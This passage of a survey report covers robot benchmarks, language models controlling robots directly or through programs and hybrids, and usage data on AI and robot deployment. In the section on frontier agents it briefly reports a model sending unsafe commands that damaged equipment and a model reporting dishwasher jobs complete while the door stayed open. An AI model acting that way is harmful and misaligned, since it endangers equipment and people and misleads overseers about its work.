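π0.5 did best on the test for which it had no special preparation. Picking up an object and putting it down is the most common thing robots practise, while RoboDojo often requires two arms to cooperate or a part to fit into a tight hole. Even within RoboLab, π0.5 succeeded on 65.7% of attempts at counting tasks but only 10.0% at tasks that depend on knowing how to handle an object.

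Long chores lower success rates further. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, which used simulated housework, the winner fully completed the task in 12.4% of attempts. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks policies by the share of subgoals they complete, and the winner scored 26% on that measure.

RoboArena has no comparable success rate, because its volunteers judge which of two policies did better. According to NVIDIA, RoboArena's ranking agrees closely with RoboLab's. This agreement is encouraging for simulation, but it provides little evidence about harder work, because both benchmarks consist largely of pick-and-place tasks.

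Entries with the same name may also be different models. Dexmal offers one version of DM0.5 fine-tuned for RoboDojo and another, *DM05-robotwin2*, for the benchmark RoboTwin 2.0. Dexmal's *DM05 Table30v2 ALOHA* (2026) describes a third, for a single type of robot in RoboChallenge, a benchmark that uses real robots. Dexmal warns that the RoboDojo version may do much worse with a different robot or camera arrangement. A high rank on all three leaderboards would show that DM0.5 is a good starting point for fine-tuning, but not that a single version could do all the tasks.

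### Why companies report 99%

Generalist's GEN-1 reached 99% success on three selected tasks. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a study for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) conclude from interviews with roboticists that warehouse picking robots succeed more than 99% of the time. They also cite the battery maker CATL, which claims 99% success for humanoid robots that plug connectors into battery packs. These figures seem hard to reconcile with a record of 36% on RoboDojo.

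WorldScape Policy 2.5-Preview, which holds that record, still fails almost two-thirds of the time on RoboDojo. Yet a logistics company uses it at a picking station, where 环球网 reports that it handled about 500 items an hour and ran for three days without an error. It has only one job there, and the project team spent a week designing the setup, collecting data and training the model for it.

The choice of tasks alone makes a large difference to the average result. π0.5 averaged 12.8% across the 18 real RoboDojo tasks, but the average would have been 43% if Physical Intelligence had published only the three best results. Companies can also choose tasks in advance by looking for jobs that suit their robots.

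Extra data for each task explains less of GEN-1's advantage than one might expect, because GEN-1 and the policies in RoboDojo's real-world test both had about an hour of robot data per task. Giving each task its own model is not enough either. Chen and colleagues trained a small policy called ACT separately for each simulated task, and it averaged only 0.3%. GEN-1's advantage must therefore come from its much broader earlier training, its later practice through reinforcement learning, easier tasks, or some mixture of these. Running GEN-1 on RoboDojo would help to separate these explanations.

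A workplace can also keep its surroundings constant. In RoboDojo's generalization tests, DM0.5 succeeded on 18% of attempts in familiar scenes and 4% in altered ones, and a warehouse can avoid most such changes. Rivière and Denain point out that the warehouse robots already in commercial use do simple work in stable places designed around them.

Definitions of success differ too. In one simulated RoboDojo task, a robot used a ruler to line up three blocks but received no credit, because it took an average of 215 steps and the limit was 200. After revising its technique, it averaged 140 steps and passed. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm, can call for a person when it cannot handle an item. That is sensible for Amazon, but RoboDojo would count the item as a failure.

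Demonstrations of hard chores often use the loosest standard, a single success. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, such as opening a door with a key, and expected them to take years. Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Rivière and Denain report that the company's average success rate on these challenges was about 52%, with less than nine hours of task-specific data for most of them.

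The 99% figures are the relevant ones for a factory that needs a robot for one job, provided it includes the cost of tuning. They are much weaker evidence of versatility, because each covers only a few tasks, and Rivière and Denain found that companies rarely show their robots coping with new objects or places. RoboDojo is a better test of versatility, but its designers made it deliberately hard, and a 36% success rate there does not mean that robots can do 36% of useful physical work. Versatility matters most in homes, where a robot would be of little use if it needed another week of training whenever its owner bought new pans.

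## Tests of general-purpose language models controlling robots

On RoboDojo, dedicated robot models do worst on open instructions, where the robot has practised the movements but not the goal. General-purpose language models are good at interpreting unfamiliar requests, so for years researchers used them to plan a robot's work while a separate system controlled its movements. In 2026 several groups let the language model choose the movements too.

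### From planning to moving

Google's SayCan (2022) is the best-known example of the older division of labour. The robot had a fixed list of learned skills, such as finding a sponge or picking it up. A language model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step, and a separate learned function estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it in its current position. The system multiplied the two numbers and ran the skill with the highest product. If no sponge was in reach, "pick up the sponge" scored low even when the language model rated it as useful.

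This arrangement suits slow language models, because the skills can react many times a second while the planner works out the next step. But the robot can use only the skills on the list, so a better planner does not help with a job that needs a movement nobody has trained.

When the language model chooses the movements itself, the robot isn't limited to a list of actions. It can attempt anything within its reach, but the model has to get the height and angle of every grasp right. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for this kind of control. No learned policy may stand between the language model and the robot, and nobody may fine-tune the model on robot data for the test.

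### One turn of the control loop

In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the model controls a simulated robot with two arms. Each turn, it receives images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, along with seven numbers for each hand: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far the gripper is open. It replies with a short explanation and new target values for any of these numbers. To pick up a pair of scissors, for example, it might set the right hand's target position just above them, with the gripper open.

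Ordinary geometry software turns the target into joint angles, a calculation called inverse kinematics. For a flat arm with two links of lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$ and a target at $(x,y)$, the angles are

$$\cos\theta_2=\frac{x^2+y^2-L_1^2-L_2^2}{2L_1L_2},\qquad \theta_1=\operatorname{atan2}(y,x)-\operatorname{atan2}(L_2\sin\theta_2,\;L_1+L_2\cos\theta_2)$$

where $\theta_1$ is the angle of the upper arm above the horizontal, $\theta_2$ is the bend at the elbow, and $\operatorname{atan2}(y,x)$ is the direction of the point $(x,y)$. If both links are 30 cm long and the target is 30 cm out and 30 cm up, one solution is $\theta_1=0°$ and $\theta_2=90°$, so the upper arm lies flat and the forearm points straight up. A target more than 60 cm away would require a cosine above 1, which is impossible. The robot in the test has six joints per arm, but the principle is the same, and the software sends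 back an error when it cannot reach a target.

If the target is reachable, the software plans a path and the arm follows it at 25 commands a second. The model then receives new images and the hand's measured distance from the target. An attempt can last up to 100 turns. The model's input keeps all the earlier text but only the images from the last two turns.

### Results by control method

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July, compared several ways of connecting language models to robots. The results depended as much on the connection as on the model.

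Direct control was the hardest. On 40 simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, the models completed between 0 and 5.5% of attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview had the highest rate. Newer models generally got further before failing and were more likely to reach and grasp the right object. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot balanced but could not make it stand up.

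The models did better when they wrote a controller, a short program that reads the sensors and sets the motors without further help. The best program balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test required. Models could also train small policies by reinforcement learning, and GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained the best ones for legged robots. But no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor by any of these methods.

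Success on the kitchen tasks rose sharply when the language model supervised a VLA called MolmoAct and could accept, change or replace each movement it proposed. But every supervised system did worse than MolmoAct on its own, because the language models kept overriding good movements. The supervisors were more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share of them.

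Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor that they could place on the gripper camera's image to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. On a set of ten kitchen tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate under direct control from 6% to 32%. Depth maps, which contain much the same information for the whole image, made little difference.

In a few tests with a real Go2, models had similar trouble locating things. While looking for a table, Grok 4.1 Fast mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table itself and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. No model completed a lap of the office corridors with the robot.

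### The speed gap

Berman and colleagues paused the simulation for legged robots while the language model worked, because the models are far too slow to balance a robot in real time. Direct control would need about 83 decisions a second. Without extended reasoning, the models they tested could make only 0.2 to 0.4. The shortfall is therefore

$$\frac{83}{0.4}\approx 208\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{83}{0.2}=415$$

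which is a factor of roughly 200 to 400. Since $\log_2 208\approx7.7$ and $\log_2 415\approx8.7$, speed would have to double about eight times. That would take eight years at one doubling a year, or four years at two.

A model can also send several commands in one reply, as VLAs do. But at 0.3 replies a second, each reply would have to cover about 277 commands, and a robot that started to tip over would fall before the next reply arrived.

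In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) asked Astra to walk a simulated humanoid through an obstacle course. Each reply had to contain 1,625 consistent numbers describing half a second of motion, which a separate trained controller then followed. None of the five attempts reached the goal even though the simulation waited for every reply, so speed was not the only obstacle. In the last attempt, Astra needed 250 replies averaging 39.9 seconds each, or about 2.8 hours, to produce 30 seconds of motion. A dedicated motion planner needed about 0.08 seconds per plan and got the robot to the goal in 13 seconds.

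A model can avoid the wait by writing a controller in advance. In one of Zhang and colleagues' side experiments, Astra wrote a program that played a simulated piano with two robot hands, setting 45 joint targets every twentieth of a second. After 33 tries at a two-handed "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", Astra scored 0.902 on a scale where 1 means every note was right and none was missing. A controller trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.886 in the same set-up. But on a Chopin excerpt, Astra reached only 0.599 after 150 tries. The finished "Twinkle" program was also much less versatile than the model that wrote it. On scales it was not written to play, it scored 0.903 in C major but 0.556 in D major, which uses black keys.

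Most of the successes so far have come from robot arms fixed to a table, which can wait for the next command as long as nothing in the scene moves.

### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran Astra on all 42 of RoboDojo's simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Its average success rate was 22.5%, compared with 19.3% for DM0.5, the best of the 40 dedicated policies on the public leaderboard at the time. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.9% and DeepSeek-Flash 1.9% with the same camera images, commands and conversion software, so the software around the model cannot account for Astra's result.

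Astra and the dedicated policies succeeded on very different tasks.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best dedicated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60.0% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation with number blocks | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Build a tower | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| Play a matching tile in mahjong | 0.0% | 90.0% |

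In the mahjong task, Astra could pick out the right tile but never completed the play. Across the open-instruction tasks, it succeeded 31.0% of the time, compared with 2.1% for DM0.5. DM0.5 did better on precision tasks, succeeding 16.8% of the time, compared with 4.0% for Astra.

Astra and the dedicated policies each had an advantage the other lacked. Astra received a description of each task and its scoring stages, taken from the benchmark's wiki, and nobody reran the dedicated policies with that text. Those policies had trained on 100 demonstrations for each of 34 tasks, while Astra had none. It is hard to say which advantage was worth more, but a customer with a new task could supply a paragraph of description much more easily than 100 demonstrations.

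Astra did worse in these tests when it was shown a demonstration. Zhang and colleagues gave it one successful example from a different arrangement of the same task and compared 340 matched attempts. Its success rate fell from 22.9% without an example to 17.9% when the example used images and hand positions, and to 12.9% when it used text. Astra may have done worse because it copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new scene. By contrast, the dedicated models GEN-1.5 and S1 can pick up a task from one demonstration.

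Astra adjusted to some strange conditions during an attempt. The researchers took eight arrangements of a simple pick-up task that it could already do, then mirrored all the camera images without telling it. Astra still succeeded in six. When they shifted every movement by a random distance averaging 10 cm, it succeeded in three. These results show that Astra was using the images it received during an attempt to correct its movements. It isn't clear whether they are unusual, because there were so few attempts and the researchers didn't test a dedicated policy in the same way.

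Zhang and colleagues stopped the tests on real robots early because Astra repeatedly sent unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. The researchers kept records of 33 attempts, of which only one, at stacking bowls, was a complete success. Those attempts were not a fair sample, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate, but a few damaged machines are enough to show that such a system needs a separate safety check on its commands. Other groups, including Robocurve, have reported better results on small sets of real tasks.

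### Letting the model write programs

Within weeks, a different harness, PyRUA-Lean, more than doubled Astra's score (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026, *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*). With PyRUA-Lean, Astra controls the robot by writing short Python programs. A typical program locates a cup, moves the hand above it, lowers the hand, closes the gripper and checks from the gripper's width whether it is holding something. If not, the program can try again without waiting for the language model.

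PyRUA-Lean includes a segmentation model, which outlines a named object in an image so that the software can calculate the object's position from several cameras. It has no ready-made command for picking up or placing an object, and no dedicated robot model. On RoboDojo it reached 51.6%, compared with 36.1% for the best dedicated model as of December and 76% for expert human operators.

| Ability | DM0.5, top dedicated model in early September | Astra, direct control | VPP2, top dedicated model on 9 October | Astra with PyRUA-Lean |
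|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 11.0% | 30.5% | 29.5% | 45.8% |
| Precision | 16.8% | 4.0% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Long sequences | 19.5% | 8.3% | 37.0% | 48.0% |
| Memory | 47.4% | 38.7% | 55.6% | 63.0% |
| Open instructions | 2.1% | 31.0% | 4.1% | 64.0% |
| Average | 19.3% | 22.5% | 32.3% | 51.6% |

PyRUA-Lean differed from Zhang and colleagues' tests in several ways at once. It used programs, the segmentation model and a higher level of reasoning effort. It also left out the task descriptions from the wiki, which suggests that Astra's earlier result did not depend mainly on them.

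Another experiment better isolates the effect of programs. On 700 simulated tasks from other benchmarks, Si and colleagues compared how Astra did when it had to call robot commands one at a time and when it could combine the same commands in programs. Programs raised the success rate from 63.1% to 71.7%. On tasks that Astra solved both ways, they also cut the number of calls to the language model from 17.0 to 8.7 per attempt and the cost from $1.63 to $0.74.

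The improvement on RoboDojo was uneven. PyRUA-Lean stacked blocks successfully every time but never pressed a button a given number of times, a task VPP2 completes 96% of the time. Astra had succeeded at the same button task in 5 of 10 matched attempts under direct control, so a harness can evidently remove abilities as well as add them. Si and colleagues suspect that the programs could not tell whether a press had registered.

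### Working with a dedicated robot model

In a hybrid system, the language model uses a dedicated robot model for some of the movement. The Galbot team tested this on ten RoboDojo tasks, attempting each five times. The VLA π0.5 proposed a stretch of movement, and Astra either let part of it run or replaced it with a correction. The hybrid succeeded in 48% of attempts, compared with 26% for Astra alone. Published results for π0.5 on the same mix of tasks come to about 16%. Astra supplied only 14.4% of the movement steps, so a few well-timed corrections seem to explain much of the improvement over π0.5.

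Combining Astra with a dedicated robot model is less useful when the dedicated model hasn't been trained for the task. On ten tasks from RoboLab, a test π0.5 had not been trained for, π0.5 succeeded 36% of the time, Astra 98% and the two together 92%. The same team found a larger effect in simulated kitchens, using a robot arm on wheels. On tasks that combined skills in ways π0.5 had not been trained on, Astra alone completed 14 of 25 attempts, the two together 9 and π0.5 alone 1.

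Current language models are poor at judging when to rely on a dedicated vision-language-action model (VLA). *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao et al., 2026) let Astra choose at each step between moving the robot itself and handing over to a VLA. Astra's success rate on 20 RoboLab tasks fell from 90.0% to 58.3% because it handed over most of the work even when the VLA was doing badly. The rate rose to 96.7% when Astra instead had to review and refine every movement the VLA proposed.

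*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison, with 510 attempts at 26 household, shop and factory tasks. The dedicated models had trained on 6,600 demonstrations of these tasks, whereas Astra received a written summary of one demonstration per task, with selected images.

| System on EBench | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 41.4% |
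| Astra, direct control | 46.7% |
| InternW0-Δ alone | 49.2% |
| Astra with π0.5 | 53.0% |
| OpenWAM-α alone | 55.3% |
| Astra with InternW0-Δ | 56.0% |

Both hybrids outperformed each of their components, but the 0.7-point gap between the best hybrid and OpenWAM-α, the best dedicated model, is too small to be meaningful given the number of attempts. Astra was strongest on short jobs, at 73.2%, and very weak on high-precision ones, at 11.3%. When fitting a peg into a hole or threading a nut, it always brought the part to the right place but usually failed at the last step.

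Astra's success rate also varied least across test conditions. With new objects, new backgrounds and reworded instructions together, it succeeded 46.2% of the time, close to its overall average. OpenWAM-α's success rate fell from 61.5% with new backgrounds alone to 44.6% with all three changes. Consistency matters for a robot that has to work in many places, although Astra performed worse than the specialist in conditions the specialist was trained on.

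The summary of a demonstration helped on some tasks. It raised Astra's successes from 1 in 20 to 13 in 20 on a task that needed two hands to work together, but successes stayed at 3 in 20 on a task that involved fitting a gear. An example seems to help when Astra lacks a plan, but to do little when the difficulty is precise movement.

### Why language models can do this at all

To find out which ability makes the difference, Wu and colleagues first tested Astra on 20 RoboLab tasks, changing one part of the harness at a time. Astra's success rate was 20.0% when it had to work out joint angles itself and 43.3% when inverse kinematics software could do it. The rate was 40.0% when Astra had to specify every small step of a movement and 58.3% when it only had to give a position a few steps ahead. Sharper images raised the rate from 65.0% to 83.3%, and removing the wrist camera cut it from 65.0%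 to 30.0%.

They conclude that Astra's strength is in estimating where things are, and that knowledge of how arms move contributes very little. A direct test of its position estimates supports this. Higher reasoning effort and sharper images, which generally helped the robot succeed, also reduced Astra's average error. The error was still 9.1 cm at best, far too large to grasp a cup on the first try. It fell to 7.2 cm when the camera moved closer. This may be why the loop works, since the hand can start in roughly the right direction and improve its aim on the way.

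Each result in this series comes from only 60 attempts, so gaps of ten points could easily be due to chance. Medium reasoning effort beat high effort by 6.6 points, for instance, but that difference is probably noise. The cameras' effects are large enough to trust. With its final settings, the system succeeded in 83.3% of attempts across all 120 RoboLab tasks and in 15 of 20 attempts on a real arm. It stacked blocks and packed fruit every time, but washed a dish in only 2 of 5 attempts because it had trouble finding a small tap switch.

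*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Embodied Agent Arena, which tests spatial questions, planning and robot manipulation separately. Its comparison of ten models suggests that controlling a robot takes more than understanding space. Qwen-Max and Astra answered similar shares of the spatial questions correctly (68.9% and 69.4%), but Qwen-Max succeeded in 9.3% of manipulation cases and Astra in 41.8%. Qwen-Max was also much worse at planning (36.9% against 80.3%), so it may be unable to keep track of a job and notice what has gone wrong. Its estimates of distance were somewhat worse too, so Wu and colleagues' explanation remains possible.

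The Arena also shows that three companies, not just Astra's developer, now have general-purpose models that can do this kind of work. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest manipulation score, at 47.8%, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 44.0%. Each model attempted each of the 182 cases only once, so the order of these two and Astra could be luck, but their lead over the other seven models is too large to be luck, since the next best scored 24.7%.

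Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRoboCritic*, had Astra state the purpose of each movement across 12 benchmarks, then judged whether the movement achieved it. About half of the successful attempts (49.8%) contained at least one failed movement that Astra later corrected. Failed grasps were the most common problem overall, but poor alignment was the main problem in tasks with tight fits.

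Movements toward the wrong object made up 0.2% of the failures, but this category includes only movements that contradicted Astra's own stated purpose. If Astra chose the wrong cup and picked it up cleanly, the movement counted as a success. The low figure is therefore good evidence that Astra does what it sets out to do, but weaker evidence that it sets out to do the right thing. In the EBench tests, for example, it ended seven attempts at loading a dishwasher by reporting that the job was complete while the door was still open.

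### Will general models replace dedicated ones?

The first argument for replacement is that companies already pay to improve language models for office work, coding and research, and robots benefit at no extra cost. Yao and colleagues point out that robot data alone could hardly match the scale of that training. Astra scored 22.5% on RoboDojo, up from 0.9% for GPT-5.5, and there is no sign that OpenAI had to collect demonstrations of RoboDojo's tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude, more moderately, that future robot models may need much less imitation of low-level movement.

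Zhang and colleagues think fast and precise trained policies will still be needed, and the Galbot team's results suggest the same. Dedicated models are also improving quickly. By 9 October, a month after Astra had led the board, nine newer entries, most of them dedicated models, had passed Astra's direct-control score. OpenAI reorganised its robotics team in November, but that is weak evidence about which approach will work. The main objections to relying on a general model concern speed, precision, cost and whether it can run on board the robot.

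By the arithmetic above, language models will be too slow to control walking or catching directly for some years, unless someone finds a workaround. Having the model write a program to control the robot is a partial workaround, because the program can react quickly, but only to events the model wrote it to handle.

Precision looks less like a fixed limit than it did in September. The same model went from 4.0% to 37.3% on RoboDojo's precision tasks when it could measure positions properly. But when the Galbot team asked Astra to keep a cylinder turning within a robot hand's fingers, it stayed on target 0.5% of the time, while a policy trained only for that task managed 76.9%. Better vision may not fix this, because cameras show little of what happens where a finger touches an object.

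Whether a general model is cheaper than a dedicated one depends on how often the job is repeated. A RoboDojo attempt with PyRUA-Lean took 12.7 minutes and about $2.40 in language model fees. In the earlier cost formula, the general model has almost no adaptation cost $a$ but a high extra cost per use $d$. Suppose, hypothetically, that a dedicated model costs $10,000 to prepare for one job and almost nothing to run. The general model is then cheaper for up to about 4,200 uses. A household might never request the same chore that many times. The picking station that handles 500 items an hour would reach that number in a little over eight hours, and it could not wait minutes for each item.

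Prices will probably fall, and hybrids already save money. Over 50 RoboDojo attempts, the Galbot team's direct control used 1.13 billion tokens and its hybrid used 620 million. The hybrid also succeeded more often, so it needed about 26 million tokens per success instead of 87 million.

The largest language models run in data centres, so a robot that depends on one stops working when it loses its connection. Si and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a small open model to write PyRUA-Lean programs. The model has four billion weights, about as many as the backbone of π0.7. After practice on 45 tasks, its success rate on 655 others rose from 18.8% to 44.1%, compared with 71.7% for Astra on the full set of 700. It still used dedicated robot models for some of the movements. If this approach keeps improving, the model on board the robot could be a small general one trained for robots,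 which would be hard to classify as either a general-purpose model or a dedicated robot model.

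## What deployed AI systems and robots are used for

Usage records show which tasks people choose to give AI systems and robots, whereas tests cover tasks chosen by the testers. According to these records, people already use language models for thousands of different tasks. Most robots seem to do one job each, even when their owners could reprogram them for others.

### Matching conversations to jobs

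The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people use Claude for. For *Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in February. They came from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, and from its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. An automated system matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks. For example, a conversation about why a program keeps crashing probably counts as "modifying software to correct errors".

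Matching conversations to O*NET occupations is imprecise because O*NET describes paid work, and many people use Claude for other things. Even a student's homework has to go under some occupation. In *Economic primitives*, the January edition, Anthropic (2026) put 15% of Claude.ai conversations under education and libraries. Most of these were help with coursework, so the figure doesn't mean that schools have automated teaching.

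The January edition found more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai in November 2025, which is more than 15% of the nearly 20,000 tasks O*NET lists. Across all editions up to then, about 49% of jobs had at least a quarter of their tasks in the data. Both figures count any task people bring to Claude, regardless of how well Claude does it.

Much of the use falls on a few tasks. The table shows what share of it the ten most common tasks made up.

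| Sample | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | Not yet tracked |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% |

The drop on Claude.ai in February mostly reflects changes in who was using it and where, rather than a broadening of what Claude can do. Programmers were moving to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose traffic counts under the API. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Almost all the tasks had appeared in earlier samples, and the 49% figure for jobs barely changed.

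Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, between the two samples, but this did not quickly bring new kinds of work, or at least none that O*NET's categories capture. Because O*NET's list of tasks is fixed, it can't show whether people gave the model harder versions of the same task.

API customers mostly automate, and a company that automates one process may send the same kind of request thousands of times, which could explain why API use is more concentrated. The true concentration may be even higher, because Claude Code splits a programming job into many small calls that the matching system labels as different tasks.

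For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) also sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common output, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Requests also vary by time of day. People ask for sleep advice at around 5 a.m. and news at 7 a.m., and recipe requests at 6 p.m. are 2.3 times their average rate. Claude needs almost no adaptation for each of these uses.

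People also hand over more of the work in some settings than in others. When someone writes a blog post or article with Claude in the chat products, the median conversation has 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. A count of tasks would not show that the person did much more of the work in the chat products.

Physical work, such as construction, driving and preparing food, makes up a smaller share of Claude sessions than of US employment. Computer and mathematical work makes up roughly a third of conversations on Claude.ai but only 4% of US jobs. These figures cover one company's users, and another company's users could have quite different habits.

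### Why use is not success

A draft contract counts as legal work in these data even if the lawyer throws it away. Anthropic does estimate success, but by asking Claude to judge the conversation. *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), a summary of the January edition, reports that by this measure Claude succeeded on 66% of tasks that require a college education. The success rate was lower for tasks that would take a person longer, as in OSWorld 2.0.

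Claude's judgement could be wrong in either direction, because a user may leave with a good answer without saying so, or may find a serious mistake a week after the transcript ends.

The success rate also depends on which tasks people choose. Suppose an office worker has ten equally common tasks, and an AI succeeds 90% of the time on five of them and 10% of the time on the rest. If she tries it on everything, the success rate is 50%. Once she learns to use it only for the first five, the rate rises to 90%, although the model has not changed.

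People may get better results from Claude as they gain experience with it. Those who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. When Anthropic compared the two groups on the same tasks, the gap shrank to about 3 points, and with further controls it was about 4. Long-standing users may have learned to ask better questions. But the sample leaves out everyone who gave up on Claude, so part of the gap could exist because people who had more success were more likely to keep using it.

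Usage can also understate what a model can do, because people haven't tried it on every task. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 regular users, who thought AI could do a larger share of their work than the usage data for their occupations showed. About 30% of them worked in computing or mathematics, so they don't represent workers in general.

Anthropic's best attempt to deal with these problems is a measure that weights each task by Claude's success rate and by the task's importance to the job. It resembles the coverage formula but gives partial credit instead of using a threshold. Using it, Anthropic found that Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects, although Claude still judged its own success.

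### How many robots there are, and what they do

Factories used five million industrial robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China installed 354,000 robots that year, 59% of all new ones. The next table's figures for other kinds of robot come from LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which reprints IFR's release.

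| Type of robot | Installed or sold in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | More than 600,000 | +11% |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 | +24% |
| Surgical robots | 8,400 | +57% |
| Consumer service robots | Almost 34.2 million | +37% |
| Full-size humanoids (over 140 cm tall) | About 7,000 | Not given |

The service-robot figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers. IFR doesn't scale them up to the whole industry and strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's.

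IFR names most of its robot categories after a job, which gives some idea of how many robots do one fixed job, though its published figures don't include a count. Transport and logistics made up 47% of professional service robots in 2025, followed by hospitality and then cleaning, mainly of floors. Most of these jobs need only what Chollet calls local generalization. Industrial robots are multipurpose by definition, but many work in systems set up for one job.

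Humanoid robots look most like generalists, but there are still very few of them. Factories installed more than 85 industrial robots for every full-size humanoid sold. IFR finds that most current uses of humanoids are specialized and often need a person to operate the robot remotely.

### One model in several jobs

Amazon had deployed a million robots by July 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Amazon launches new AI foundation model, deploys 1 millionth robot* (2025). By December 2026, about 500 of its production robots were running FAR-1, a single model for several jobs. Their daily use in production is much better evidence than a demonstration video, but they make up at most one in 2,000 of Amazon's robots.

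Few companies publish a notice when they withdraw a machine, so a list of announced deployments will tend to include some that have ended. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, an Amazon system that coordinates several robotic arms. Four months later Amazon added a note saying, without giving a reason, that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep using the underlying technology.

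Other companies use one model for several steps of the same job. Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots, introduced PRIME-1 in January 2025. The model handles three-dimensional vision, picking and quality control. The company trained it on 20 million images from more than 150,000 hours of warehouse work. Using one model probably saves the company from maintaining separate ones, but all three steps are part of parcel handling.

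The Japanese company Telexistence goes a little further, with robots that do several tasks at convenience store counters, such as checking out a bottled drink, according to a blog post by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Telexistence fine-tunes VLAs for these tasks on demonstrations that people record by teleoperation. Each new task therefore probably needs more human work, although the robot can stay where it is.

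The best-known factory trial of a humanoid took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure 02 robots, made by the company Figure, handled more than 90,000 components there for over 30,000 vehicles, according to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026). That is about three components per vehicle, which suggests the robots repeated one narrow job.

Fox gives no failure count for the trial, so it is hard to judge the robots' reliability from the total of 90,000 components handled. They would have failed about 900 times at a 99% success rate and about 90 times at 99.9%. They could have reached the total at either rate, as long as someone was there to correct the failures.

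A record is much more useful when it includes failures, even if the number is zero. If a machine has no failures in $n$ independent attempts, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A picking station running WorldScape Policy 2.5-Preview reportedly handled about 500 items an hour for three days without an error. If it worked eight hours a day and "without an error" means that it handled every item correctly, it made about 12,000 successful picks, and its true failure rate is probably below one in 4,000. This is strong evidence of how reliably the system does one job at one station, but it doesn't show how well the system would do any other job.

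Some humanoid makers are trying their robots in new kinds of work. The security company Asylon will test Agility's humanoid Digit on aircraft inspections at a US Air Force base under an 18-month contract, AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reported in December 2026. This is Digit's first use in defence. The contract shows that the customer thinks the job is worth trying, but there are no results yet.

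### Trials in homes

Homes are a harder test, because furniture varies from home to home and the owner won't rearrange it for the robot. In October 2026 Figure announced Helix 2.5, a model for its Figure 03 humanoid, and reported on a trial in 30 homes around the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. Figure had trained earlier versions of Helix on data from the places where they would work, but it collected none in these homes.

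Fox reports that the robot completed the whole task in 56% of attempts. An otherwise identical system without the new broad training did so in 8%, which is good evidence that the training caused the improvement. The training data came mainly from Index, a collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities.

More than 90,000 people contribute to Index each week. Together they add about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or roughly 350,000 hours a week, which is about four hours per person. At this rate, Figure collects half a million hours every ten days, as much as Generalist had in April. It is unclear how much of this is useful, since four hours of someone washing up may teach a robot little more than the first hour did.

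A success rate of 56% is impressive for unfamiliar homes but would be frustrating to live with. A household that asked for three chores a day would average more than one failure daily, and if failures were independent, all three chores would succeed on about 18% of days. Figure chose the chores, and Fox's account doesn't include the number of attempts, the hours worked or how often a person stepped in.

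That last omission matters because remote operation has been common in home robots. TechRadar's preview *Robots in 2026* described 1X's home robot Neo as heavily reliant on teleoperation, based on early reports. It also described a Tesla Optimus robot that was serving drinks at an event when it raised its hands to its head, as if to take off a headset, and fell over. Its remote operator had apparently just taken off a headset.

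When a person operates a robot remotely and chooses its movements, the versatility is mostly the person's. Teleoperation also limits how much labour a robot saves. If a robot needs its operator for a fifth of the time, one operator can look after at most five robots, and fewer if two need help at once. A deployment record that leaves out operator hours therefore can't show how much work the robot has taken over.

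### What the body allows

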